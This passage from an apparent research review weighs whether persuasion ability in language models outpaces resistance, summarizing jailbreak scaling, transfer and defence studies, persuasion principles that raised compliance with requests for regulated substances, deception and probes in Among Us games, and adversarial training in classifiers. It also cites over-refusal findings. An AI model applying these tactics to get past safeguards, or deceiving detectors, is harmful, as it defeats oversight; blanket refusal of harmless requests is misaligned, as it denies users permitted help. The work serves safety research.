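Sadab and colleagues did two training experiments, and these bear on the asymmetry more directly than any correlation between finished models.

In the first, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 persuasive dialogues from eight subject areas, including charity, health and finance. The model always spoke as the persuader, so it almost never practised declining a request. When it was the target of persuasion, it gave away 12% of its money before this training and 84% afterwards.

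Its persuasion improved much less. Excluding games that failed for technical reasons, the original model took about 18% of the money, and the fine-tuned version took 19.8%. The reported figure for the original model is only 9.1% because a technical failure ended half of its games as persuader on the first turn, and the researchers scored those games as zero. The true gain may be several points larger than the two or so points these figures suggest, because the original model had the advantage of playing against its own fine-tuned version, the easiest target in the tournament.

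Training a model to persuade weakened its resistance to persuasion far more than it improved its ability to persuade. This fits poorly with the idea that the two are one ability. Companies that fine-tune fundraising or sales assistants may also make them easier to persuade without noticing. The usual safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and asking for a donation isn't harmful, so they would not reveal the problem.

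The cause of the collapse is less clear. Besides teaching persuasion, the training data taught the model to open most replies with a short expression of empathy, and it contained almost no refusals. A second fine-tuned model, based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave away 43%, but the tournament didn't include its original version for comparison. Fine-tuning on the same dialogues plus some polite refusals would show whether learning to persuade caused the collapse or whether the model had just become less likely to refuse because it saw so few refusals in training.

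The second experiment trained each role separately through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate transcripts from better models. The student was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. One copy learned from 595 messages that two DeepSeek persuaders wrote in games where they got money. Another copy learned from 842 messages that two Grok targets wrote in games where they lost nothing. The researchers used the same training recipe for both copies.

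The trained persuader took 68.0% of the money from two small models it had not played in training, up from 43.6% for the untrained student. The trained target lost 1.0% of its money, down from 94.8% before training. When the four versions of the student played each other, the targets gave away the following shares of their money.

| | Untrained target | Trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained persuader | 90.6% | 0.0% |
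| Trained persuader | 99.0% | 2.1% |

The target's greater room to improve explains only part of the difference. The persuader made 43% of the possible improvement against its opponents, and the target made 99%. The persuader's gain is also less certain. Its confidence interval runs from 8.9 to 39.8 points, and in an earlier run against a slightly different pair of opponents, the persuader gained 15.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

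These results challenge the suspicion that influence will outpace resistance. With the same student and a similar amount of data, resistance was much easier to train than persuasion. It also held up against opponents that were absent from the training transcripts, although one of them, the trained persuader, had learned from the two DeepSeek models, which accounted for 16% of the target's training examples. The persuader learned to ask more skilfully but got almost nothing from the trained target.

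But they don't settle the matter, because refusing everything is a winning strategy in this game. The target trained only on games in which it gave nothing, and after training it kept all of its money in 98% of its games. The game has no good requests, so nobody knows what share of them the target would accept.

Adding some worthwhile offers to the game would help test whether a target has learned to judge requests. For example, some persuaders could offer to return $60 for every $40 the target gives, with a guarantee that the target can verify. A target that had learned this would accept these offers and still turn down the fundraisers.

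Blanket refusal is the right policy for some jobs. A purchasing agent with no authority to make donations should turn down every appeal for one, however good the cause. For such agents, distillation is already a useful fix, and it took only 842 examples.

The experiment also trained and tested the target in the same game with the same instructions, so it can't show whether the resistance would transfer to a new domain. *AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026) describes a related game that could serve as the new domain, in which one model tries to extract information and the other tries to withhold it. Training a target to protect money and a persuader to obtain it, then testing both in the game about information, would come close to the ideal experiment.

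### Steady persuaders and unsteady targets

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for the asymmetry because it compares the same models on two kinds of claim, matters of opinion and misinformation. In the main experiment, five models played both persuader and target. The target rated its agreement with the claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far the persuader raised that rating over a conversation of up to nine messages.

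The models' effectiveness as persuaders was fairly stable. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were the most effective on matters of opinion, in both short and long conversations, and Llama 3.3 70B was also the most effective on misinformation. Resistance to persuasion was much less stable. GPT-4o resisted misinformation over 50% better than Llama 3.3 70B did. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o was the most resistant model when the persuader sent a single message, but in longer conversations it was less resistant than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

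The models persuade about equally well on both kinds of claim, but their resistance varies more, as we would expect if persuasive skill generalizes better than resistance. However, results on two kinds of claim are weak evidence for a general rule, and a good target should treat the two differently. It should reject misinformation, but it may reasonably move towards a good argument on a matter of opinion. A model that is firm about facts and flexible about opinions would look inconsistent in this comparison even if it behaved well throughout.

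Some of the persuaders' success on misinformation was also spurious. Bozdag and colleagues noticed that strong targets sometimes talked weak persuaders out of the false claim, then reported agreement with the persuader's new, correct position. When the researchers reminded targets of the original claim and asked for a final decision, agreement fell sharply. They believe this confusion explains why Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest persuader on matters of opinion, did unexpectedly well on misinformation.

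However, some of the agreement was more than superficial. In a follow-up test, targets answered a multiple-choice question about the false claim. In 64% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, the target both supported the claim and picked the false answer.

In tests of additional models, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was both an effective persuader and a resistant target. This counts against another theory, that the two skills trade off against each other. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis, reported such a trade-off among nine fairly small models. Each model played characters with different backgrounds, who wrote arguments about propaganda claims and read each other's. Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini were among the most effective persuaders and also the easiest to persuade. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was the hardest to persuade and a weak persuader.

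Even in that group, Llama 3.1 8B was a clear exception, as it was both the second most effective persuader and one of the most resistant targets. The measure of persuasion is a bigger problem. Roy asked each target five questions about a claim before and after it read an argument, then calculated how far the pattern of answers had changed using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ignores the direction of change. A target that read an argument against a claim and came to believe the claim more strongly would count as persuaded. A model whose answers shift whenever the prompt gets longer, regardless of what was added, would also look highly persuadable.

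The thesis did not include a control in which each target read an irrelevant paragraph of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the change had nothing to do with the argument. This makes the thesis weak evidence for a trade-off. It does repeat the finding that targets differ more than persuaders. The best persuader's average score was only about 26% higher than the weakest Qwen model's, while the most easily persuaded target's score was about six times the most resistant target's, though unstable answers may also account for part of that range.

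### Deceiving and detecting in Among Us

The most direct claim that influence is pulling ahead of resistance comes from *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), in which 18 models played a text version of the party game of the same name. In the game, two secret impostors on a spaceship try to kill five crewmates. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors. The impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting until time runs out. Whenever a player reports a body or calls a meeting, everyone discusses who the impostors might be and then votes. The models got the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

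Over 2,054 games, each model earned a deception rating from its results as impostor and a detection rating from its results as crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were about the same as those of smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that AI progress is improving the ability to deceive more than the ability to detect deception.

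The rating method could produce part of this result. The five crewmates share one win or loss and the two impostors share another, so a model's own skill affects its detection rating less than its deception rating. Suppose a team plays as well as the average of its members. A model 200 Elo points better at detecting than everyone else raises the crew's average by only 40 points. The crew wins about 56% of its games, and the model's detection rating settles about 40 points above the others. A model 200 points better at deceiving raises the impostors' average by 100 points. They win about 64% of their games, and the model's deception rating settles about 100 points above the others.

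Equal differences in skill would therefore look 2.5 times as large in the deception ratings as in the detection ratings. On a plot of one rating against the other, models that are strong in both roles would seem especially good at deceiving, as the reasoning models do.

Sharing results can shrink a real difference but not remove it. If all models appeared equally often, each played about 570 games as a crewmate, which is enough to measure its win rate to within about two percentage points. A 200-point advantage in detection should still have been visible. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that newer models had higher deception ratings, but they saw no such trend in detection. Newer models probably did improve less at detection than at deception, though the ratings exaggerate the difference.

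A model could also be good at detecting impostors and still lose, because a crewmate that spots one has to convince the others before the vote. Detection in this game therefore partly depends on persuasion. The crew can also win without detecting anyone by finishing its tasks, and impostors can win without telling many lies by killing players who are alone. In a set of games between two of the models, 77% of the actions involved no speech.

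Having one model play the whole crew would avoid the problem of shared results, because no other model's skill would affect the crew's play. *Among Them* (2025) used this design in a similar game with one impostor and four crewmates. Eight models met in pairs, with one as the impostor and the other as the crew. Rerunning the 18-model comparison this way would show how much of the gap remains. The new comparison would also need to include current models, since those 18 all date from April 2025 or earlier.

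### Probes that detected deception in a new setting

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested a defence that doesn't rely on the target's own judgement. They trained probes on the internal activity of Phi-4, an open-weight Microsoft model, to recognize deception. For one probe, they used an existing set of contrasting honest and dishonest examples unrelated to Among Us, then tested it on Phi-4 while the model played the game.

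They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen deceptive action than to a randomly chosen honest one. The probe reached 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying, where guessing would give 0.5, without any training on the game. Probes also did well when trained on questions the model had been told to answer honestly or dishonestly.

The probe works this well in a setting absent from its training, which is evidence against the idea that every defence has to be built domain by domain. However, the second claim of the asymmetry is about the target's own resistance, and the probe gives an outside monitor a way to catch the impostor without making the crewmates harder to fool.

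The high scores may also overstate how well the probe detects deception. Deception in the game closely tracks the impostor role, which is stated in every impostor's prompt, so the probe might partly detect that the model has been given a villain's part. It sometimes reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion". It also failed on a set of plainly false answers to general questions, where the model hadn't been told to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think it failed because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone, which would suggest that the probe tracks intent rather than falsehood alone.

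The researchers found deception easier to detect than to prevent. One feature inside Llama 3.3 70B, related to promoting honesty, separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.97. When they strengthened such features to make impostors more honest, small changes had no effect and large ones made the model incoherent.

An AUROC of 0.99 also doesn't determine the threshold at which the probe should flag deception, and setting the threshold was the problem with the sycophancy probe on new forms of influence. A company could use a deception probe to monitor its own models, but a target negotiating with another company's model has no access to the internal activity that the probe needs.

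## Jailbreaks and how far attacks and safeguards transfer

Jailbreaks are probably the best-studied case of models influencing other models. The attacker tries to persuade the target to break a rule, usually one against helping with something dangerous. Researchers have run the same attacks on dozens of models, so their results can show whether an attack that works on one model also works on others, and whether a safeguard that stops one attack also stops others. These results are mostly evidence about transfer to new opponents and tactics, and less about transfer to new domains.

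### Success depends on the gap in ability

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). The attackers were 22 open-weight models, and the 29 targets included both open-weight models and commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Models with safety training often refuse to attack other models, so the researchers first removed the attackers' safeguards. The attackers then used four existing methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method, which favours the attackers.

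The measure of general ability was MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Attacks succeeded less often against targets with higher scores. This decline was slow up to a target score of about 62%, which was the strongest attacker's score, and fast above it.

To combine the two trends, Panfilov and colleagues defined a capability gap. If the attacker's exam score is $a$ and the target's is $t$, both as fractions, the gap is

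$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

It is positive when the attacker is more able and negative when the target is. For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the attack success rate $s$, which gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, for $s$ itself:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta+b)}}$$

The slope $k$ sets how much an attacker gains from a larger gap, and $b$ sets its success against an equally able target. The Elo formula has the same shape but uses ratings from contests instead of exam scores. The median curve across targets has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. On that curve, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam would succeed on 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

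The result gives evidence both for and against the worry that influence will outpace resistance. If the best attackers and the newest targets improve by the same amount on this scale, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the predicted success rate. But models already in use become easier to jailbreak, because their ability stays fixed while attackers improve. Human attackers would fall behind as new models improve, and Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people will find it harder to jailbreak future models. Their forecast assumes that a person attacks about as well as a model with an exam score of 89.8%.

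The fitted curves are only indirect evidence for this balance. The target's score is constant within each target's data, so $k$ measures only how much a better attacker gains. A better target gains equally only if different targets fall on the same curve. Some nearly do, since the curve for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely predicted the results for commercial reasoning models, which were more capable than any of the attackers. But attackers needed a bigger lead in ability to succeed against Llama 3 models, and four early Llama models resisted far better than their exam scores would predict.

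These four models show that a target doesn't need high general ability to resist strong attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect heavy safety training was the cause. Part of the resistance may have been blanket refusal, since the Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

None of the attackers had practised jailbreaking, so the study provides little evidence about whether a trained skill transfers. Panfilov and colleagues note, however, that models trained to jailbreak a particular target often do poorly against newer targets. This is some evidence against the claim that influence skill transfers, at least to new opponents. It fits the view that much of a persuader's range comes from ordinary training, and that practice against one target adds narrower skill.

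### Whether good attackers are good persuaders

Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam than with scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues count psychology, philosophy and health among the social sciences. They suggest that successful attackers may draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, but acknowledge that the correlations don't establish this.

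This result should be interpreted cautiously because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them. Every correlation was therefore high, and with only 22 attackers from a handful of families, a few models could determine which was highest. Answering multiple-choice questions about psychology is also very different from persuading someone. A more direct test would compare attackers that have the same overall score but differ in how well they persuade people in conversation.

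A later study found no clear benefit from making an attacker larger. Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, had one model spend five turns urging another to write a one-sided essay against scientific or historical consensus. When the target was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, attackers from the same family with 4, 35 and 397 billion parameters got the essay in 27%, 27% and 28% of conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, as the attacker, got it in 40%. Each figure comes from 60 conversations, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference between two sizes. The attackers still had their own safeguards and sometimes refused to make the request.

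The choice of target mattered more. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate rose from 40% to 48% against a Qwen3.5 target with only 4 billion parameters, and to 95% against Qwen2.5-7B, an older model. Training seems to affect a model's resistance more than size does.

### Attacks that work on other models

In *SoK*, a survey that also reran published attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often jailbreak prompts made for one model also work on others. They used 13 attack methods to generate prompts against four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, then sent the same prompts to three other open-weight models. The prompts worked on the new models 22% of the time on average, ranging from 4% to 43% depending on the method. The average was about 46% when the methods were run directly against the source models.

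They also report a transfer ratio, which divides an attack's success rate on the new models by its success rate on the source models. The median over the 13 methods was 0.62. Three methods had ratios above 1, probably because some prompts that failed against a well-defended source model worked on a weaker new one. A ratio can also be high just because the attack rarely worked on the source models. The method with the highest ratio, 2.62, worked on the new models only 11% of the time.

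In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models, with ten responses to each prompt, to see which pairs of models share weaknesses. Prompts that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another, especially if the two models had similar internal representations of harmless text. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Making pairs of models more alike increased transfer, so similarity is probably a cause. Attacks on image classifiers can also transfer between models.

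A prompt that works on a second model shows that the two models share a weakness, but not that the attacker has learned a general skill. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence on skill because they tested each method on ten models, with new prompts for each model. An automated search method succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests against six of the models and on 0% to 5% against the other four. A method that used a conversation of several turns, which is closer to persuasion, generalized better, succeeding on at least 25% but less than 80% of requests against every model.

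The target models' resistance was at least as uneven. One method succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1% of the time and another 79.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the lowest average attack success rate, 16.8%. Ten of the 13 methods succeeded against it less than 20% of the time, but the other three succeeded 33%, 53% and 68.5% of the time. A developer who tested o1-mini against only those ten would have thought it much safer than it was.

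### Safeguards that work on some attacks

Xu and colleagues then tested five defences against the same 13 methods on two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They scored each defence by how much it reduced an attack's success rate. If the rate is $\alpha$ without the defence and $\alpha_d$ with it, the score is

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

A score of 100% means the defence stopped every attack that would otherwise have worked. The table gives each defence's median and lowest score over the 13 methods.

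| Defence | Mistral median | Mistral lowest | Llama median | Llama lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the model's instructions | 16% | 0% | 94% | 62% |
| Separate model that screens requests | 87% | 21% | 67% | 0% |
| Detector that reads internal activity | 100% | 20% | 100% | 46% |
| Second model that rewrites answers | 39% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning against harmful output | 71% | 23% | 87% | 24% |

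The detector did best, stopping at least 96% of successful attacks for 11 of the 13 methods on both models. It did much worse against the method that uses several turns (32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama) and a method that uses other languages (20% and 49%). Each defence covered some attacks much better than others. But the study doesn't show how far any defence generalizes, because it doesn't separate attacks that resemble the defence's training data from attacks that are new to it. The detector's near-perfect scores could reflect transfer to new tactics or familiarity with most of the 13 methods.

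The same defence can also have very different effects on different models. The safety reminder stopped 94% of the attacks from a persuasion-based method that would otherwise have succeeded on Llama, but only 1% on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suspect that a reminder helps only if the model already has good safety training.

Only the fine-tuning changed the target's weights, and the attacks it handled poorly differed between the two models. It stopped 23% of one method's successful attacks on Mistral and 97% of the same method's on Llama. For another method, the figures were 80% and 29%. If this kind of training couldn't defend against certain tactics, it should have failed against the same ones on both models. Training methods designed to work against unseen attacks may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another.

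Most of the defences had little effect on Llama's accuracy in mathematics, logic and general questions. Those tests don't include harmless requests that look dangerous, which would reveal blanket refusal. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested more than 120 models and found that those with stronger safety training tend to refuse more harmless requests. A model could score 99.3 out of 100 on safety while refusing one in three harmless requests.

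### Classic persuasion still works on reasoning models

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested whether principles that influence people also weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers ran 126,000 conversations with three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and in each one asked for help making one of six regulated substances. Half of the requests used one of seven principles of persuasion, and the other half used similar wording without the principle.

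Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows the results for each principle, averaged over the three models.

| Principle | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to something smaller first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (limited time) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
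| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24% | 31% |

Commitment accounted for about a third of the total gain, and the other six principles added about 12 points each on average. Requests without any of the principles (middle column) succeeded between 19% and 57% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded them. That 38-point spread is larger than the effect of any principle, so small differences in how a persuader frames a request may matter as much as the principle it uses.

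All three models complied more under every persuasion principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The size of the increase varied a lot. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that appeals to shared identity raised compliance by 22 percentage points overall, but in one comparison they raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

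The compliance rates don't show how often these models help with dangerous requests in general, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Persuasion can't have a measurable effect on a model that always does one or the other. Meincke and Shapiro explained in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) that newer models comply less than they otherwise would when they detect a persuasion tactic, so the researchers made the tactics subtler. The consistent gains therefore show that a persuader who adapts can make each principle work on these models, though a clumsy use of the same principle might backfire.

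In a preliminary test on the older GPT-4o mini, persuasion had raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. The smaller effect on the newer models may reflect better resistance, but the preliminary test also used easier requests, such as asking the model to insult the user.

### One tactic with opposite effects

The three models in the Wharton study all responded in the same direction, but models don't do so for every tactic. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on a technique that works on people, in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for less. The smaller requests were fairly mild questions about which institution of a given kind the model thought deserved a particular criticism.

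| Model | Asked directly | After refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The technique more than doubled Claude Opus 5's compliance and almost eliminated Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not statistically significant. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public benchmarks that the models sometimes refused. None of the six models tested complied significantly more, and Claude Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

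Jordan also found that answering a harmless factual question first reduced compliance in all nine models, from 29.8% to 0.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the Wharton study, which included Haiku, the most effective principle also began with a question the model was willing to answer. The studies used different requests and opening questions, so they don't contradict each other, but a persuader that carried this approach from one setting to the other could do worse than if it had simply asked.

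A single tactic can therefore transfer poorly even if influence skill transfers well, because a skilled persuader would notice that a tactic was failing and try another. Neither study tested this, since the researchers fixed the tactic in advance.

### Which rules give way

Compliance also depends on the subject. In the main experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 each tried to persuade all three models, including a copy of itself, to write essays on six topics. There were 90 conversations per topic. The targets wrote the essay in 59% of conversations about creationism, 54% about a flat Earth and 34% about climate change denial. The rates were 12% for racial differences in intelligence, 11% for the dangers of vaccines and 1% for Holocaust denial.

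Some of the low figures reflect refusals by attacker models. Qwen3.5-397B never requested a Holocaust denial essay in its opening message, and requested the essay on race in only 13 of 30 conversations. Excluding the conversations where it was the attacker hardly changes the pattern. The figures are then 57% for creationism and 0 of 60 for Holocaust denial.

The topics also differed before the attackers had argued much. The targets wrote the creationism essay in their first reply in 24% of conversations. Developers may have set a looser rule for creationism than for Holocaust denial, since many people would see nothing wrong with helping a student argue an unpopular side in a debate. The final rates reflect both how strict each rule is and how well the model keeps to it under pressure.

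Direct requests with no argument show similar differences. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, an analysis by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never agreed to argue for clearly harmful acts, but refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost everything, including requests on the clearly harmful topics, which the older Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to 35% of the time.

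The rate of harmful answers can vary more between models than between subjects. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) found that attackers got the most harmful type of answer on 3% of requests to Claude 4 Sonnet and 90% of requests to DeepSeek-V3. The share of all replies that were this harmful ranged from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

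Subject may not be the right way to classify a model's refusals. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models always answered 263 of the rewritten requests. Their refusals depended on what the answer would let someone do, as we would expect from a general rule about harm rather than a list of forbidden topics. Such a rule is more likely to cover subjects that were absent from safety training.

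### Does safety training still lag behind ability?

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave the best-known explanation for these gaps, describing two ways in which safety training fails. One is mismatched generalization. A model learns to understand many kinds of text, but its safety training covers far fewer. It may therefore understand a forbidden request in an unusual form, such as a cipher, but fail to refuse it. The other is competing objectives, in which the attacker exploits conflicts between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that mismatched generalization persists, and that defences that work against individual techniques can fail when attackers combine those techniques.

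If mismatched generalization is the main problem, a developer has to keep extending safety training to new kinds of input, much as the second claim of the asymmetry predicts. If competing objectives are the main problem, a developer might instead improve resistance across all kinds of input at once by changing how much weight the model gives to its rules.

Results from the 13 attack methods show that greater ability can create a mismatch. A method that uses ciphers succeeded 9.5% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, but 42.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50% against Qwen3-235B, both from 2025. This is probably because a model has to understand a cipher before it can give a harmful answer to a request written in it. But the method succeeded only 0.5% of the time against o1-mini, so greater ability doesn't necessarily bring this weakness. The success rate of the method that uses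 other languages fell from 68.5% against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 17% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2% against o1-mini.

Panfilov and colleagues found that more able models were harder to jailbreak, though mostly with attacks in ordinary language, which safety training covers best. Mismatched generalization alone would make more able models easier to jailbreak, because they understand more kinds of input that their safety training missed. Xu and colleagues suggest that o1-mini did well partly because OpenAI trained it to reason about safety rules before answering. A model that does this can use its general ability to recognize a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, so its resistance can improve along with its ability.

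Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text as well as gaps in safety training. Their evidence is that similar models share weaknesses. However, similar models may also apply what they learn in safety training in similar ways, which could leave them with the same gaps. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations using only transfer between models.

Mismatched generalization is still a partial explanation for the failures of models in use in 2026. It fits the failures in long conversations, since safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, and it may explain why Claude Opus 4.6 resisted prompt injection so much better in a coding environment than in a graphical interface. But it doesn't fit the persuasion results well. Regulated drugs and climate change denial are familiar subjects, and the persuaders wrote about them in plain English.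 Claude Opus 4.7 almost certainly understood what the essays were for, and it often attached a note saying that its essay was one-sided. Competing objectives explain these failures better, so the failures are weaker evidence that resistance has to be trained separately in each domain.

Researchers could test this by training copies of a model to keep following its rules when users argue against them in plain English, using only a few subjects. If competing objectives cause most of the failures, resistance should also improve in subjects left out of the training, but not necessarily against ciphers or other unusual inputs. The test would also need to include legitimate requests backed by good arguments, to check that the model hasn't simply learned to refuse everything.

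## Robustness in image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers who test language models can't list every persuasive message, so they struggle to tell which attacks are new to a target. They can define attacks and defences exactly for image classifiers and programs that play the board game Go. Researchers in both fields have tested whether a system trained against some attacks can withstand others. These tests cover transfer to new tactics and opponents, but not to new domains, since the classifier still sorts the same kinds of picture and the Go program still plays Go.

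### Training against the worst case

An image classifier assigns a label such as "cat" or "ship" to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Suppose $x$ is a picture with the correct label $y$, and $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. Then $x+r$ is an adversarial example for the classifier $f$ if

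$$r \in S \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+r) \neq y$$

A common choice for $S$ is every change that moves no colour value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

In adversarial training, the developer looks for the most damaging change to each training picture and trains the classifier to label the altered picture correctly. If $\theta$ stands for the classifier's adjustable weights, and the loss measures how wrong its answer is, the problem is

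$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r\in S}\; \text{loss}(\theta,\, x+r,\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. Solving the inner problem exactly is usually too hard, so the training program changes the input in a few small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It repeats this search throughout training, so the classifier is always trained on attacks against its current weaknesses. A target trained on a fixed set of persuasive messages lacks this advantage. But the developer still has to choose $S$, and the training never includes a change outside it.

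### Resistance to one kind of change

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested classifiers on changes outside $S$. They used CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph is made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. One attacker could change every number by up to 0.016. Another could change the numbers in a picture by a total of up to 7.8, enough to move about eight of them from one end of the range to the other. The table shows how often each classifier gave the right label.

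| Training | Unaltered pictures | Small changes everywhere | Concentrated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against small changes everywhere | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| Against concentrated changes | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |
| Against both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

Training against small changes everywhere did little for resistance to concentrated ones. By the measure from the ideal experiment, the share of the gain that transferred was 16.4/71.0, or 0.23. When the training was against concentrated changes, the share that transferred to small changes everywhere was 53.4/66.2, or 0.81. The usual summary, that a classifier resists only the kind of change it trained on, is therefore roughly right for the first kind of training but wrong for the second.

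For some pairs of attacks, training against either one gave almost no protection against the other. When the attacker rotated and shifted the pictures, the classifier trained against small changes classified about 9% of them correctly, compared with 5.9% for the ordinary classifier. A classifier trained against rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy against small changes.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some problems this trade-off is unavoidable. In their toy problem, each picture contains one strong clue to its label and many weak clues, each only slightly better than chance. Tiny changes everywhere can reverse all the weak clues but not the strong one. A concentrated change can reverse the strong clue but not the weak ones. A cat whose weak clues have been reversed then has a cat's strong clue and a dog's weak clues, and so does a dog whose strong clue has been reversed. No classifier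 can tell these two pictures apart, so its accuracies against the two attackers, $a$ and $b$, satisfy

$$a + b \leq 1$$

The classifier can rely on the strong clue and defeat the first attacker, or rely on the weak clues and defeat the second. A target of persuasion might face a similar choice. If it relies on one trusted source, many weak arguments won't persuade it, but someone who fakes the source will. If it goes by the number of arguments instead, someone can persuade it with many weak ones.

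The trade-off on real photographs was much milder. The classifier trained against both kinds of change lost only four or five percentage points of accuracy on each, and it was right 61.1% of the time when the attacker could choose the more damaging kind for each picture. But Tramèr and Boneh had to know both kinds in advance. Attackers can also combine different kinds of change. A classifier trained against both small changes and rotations was right 65.7% of the time when the attacker had to choose one, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them.

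Their experiments on handwritten digits show how a weak attack can make resistance look more general than it is. A classifier trained against small changes everywhere kept 66.9% accuracy against one concentrated attack but only 15.0% against another. The first attack relied on measuring how slight changes in each pixel affect the loss. The classifier had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so slight changes had no effect and the measurements didn't show which pixels to change. The second attack didn't need these measurements. Against the best attack for each digit, accuracy was 12.1%, no better than the 12.4% of an ordinary classifier. A language model could likewise pass a test of unseen persuasion tactics if the test persuader uses them clumsily.

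### How much data resistance needs

Even when the attacks in training and testing are of the same kind, resistance can be expensive to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a toy problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each picture consists of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z$$

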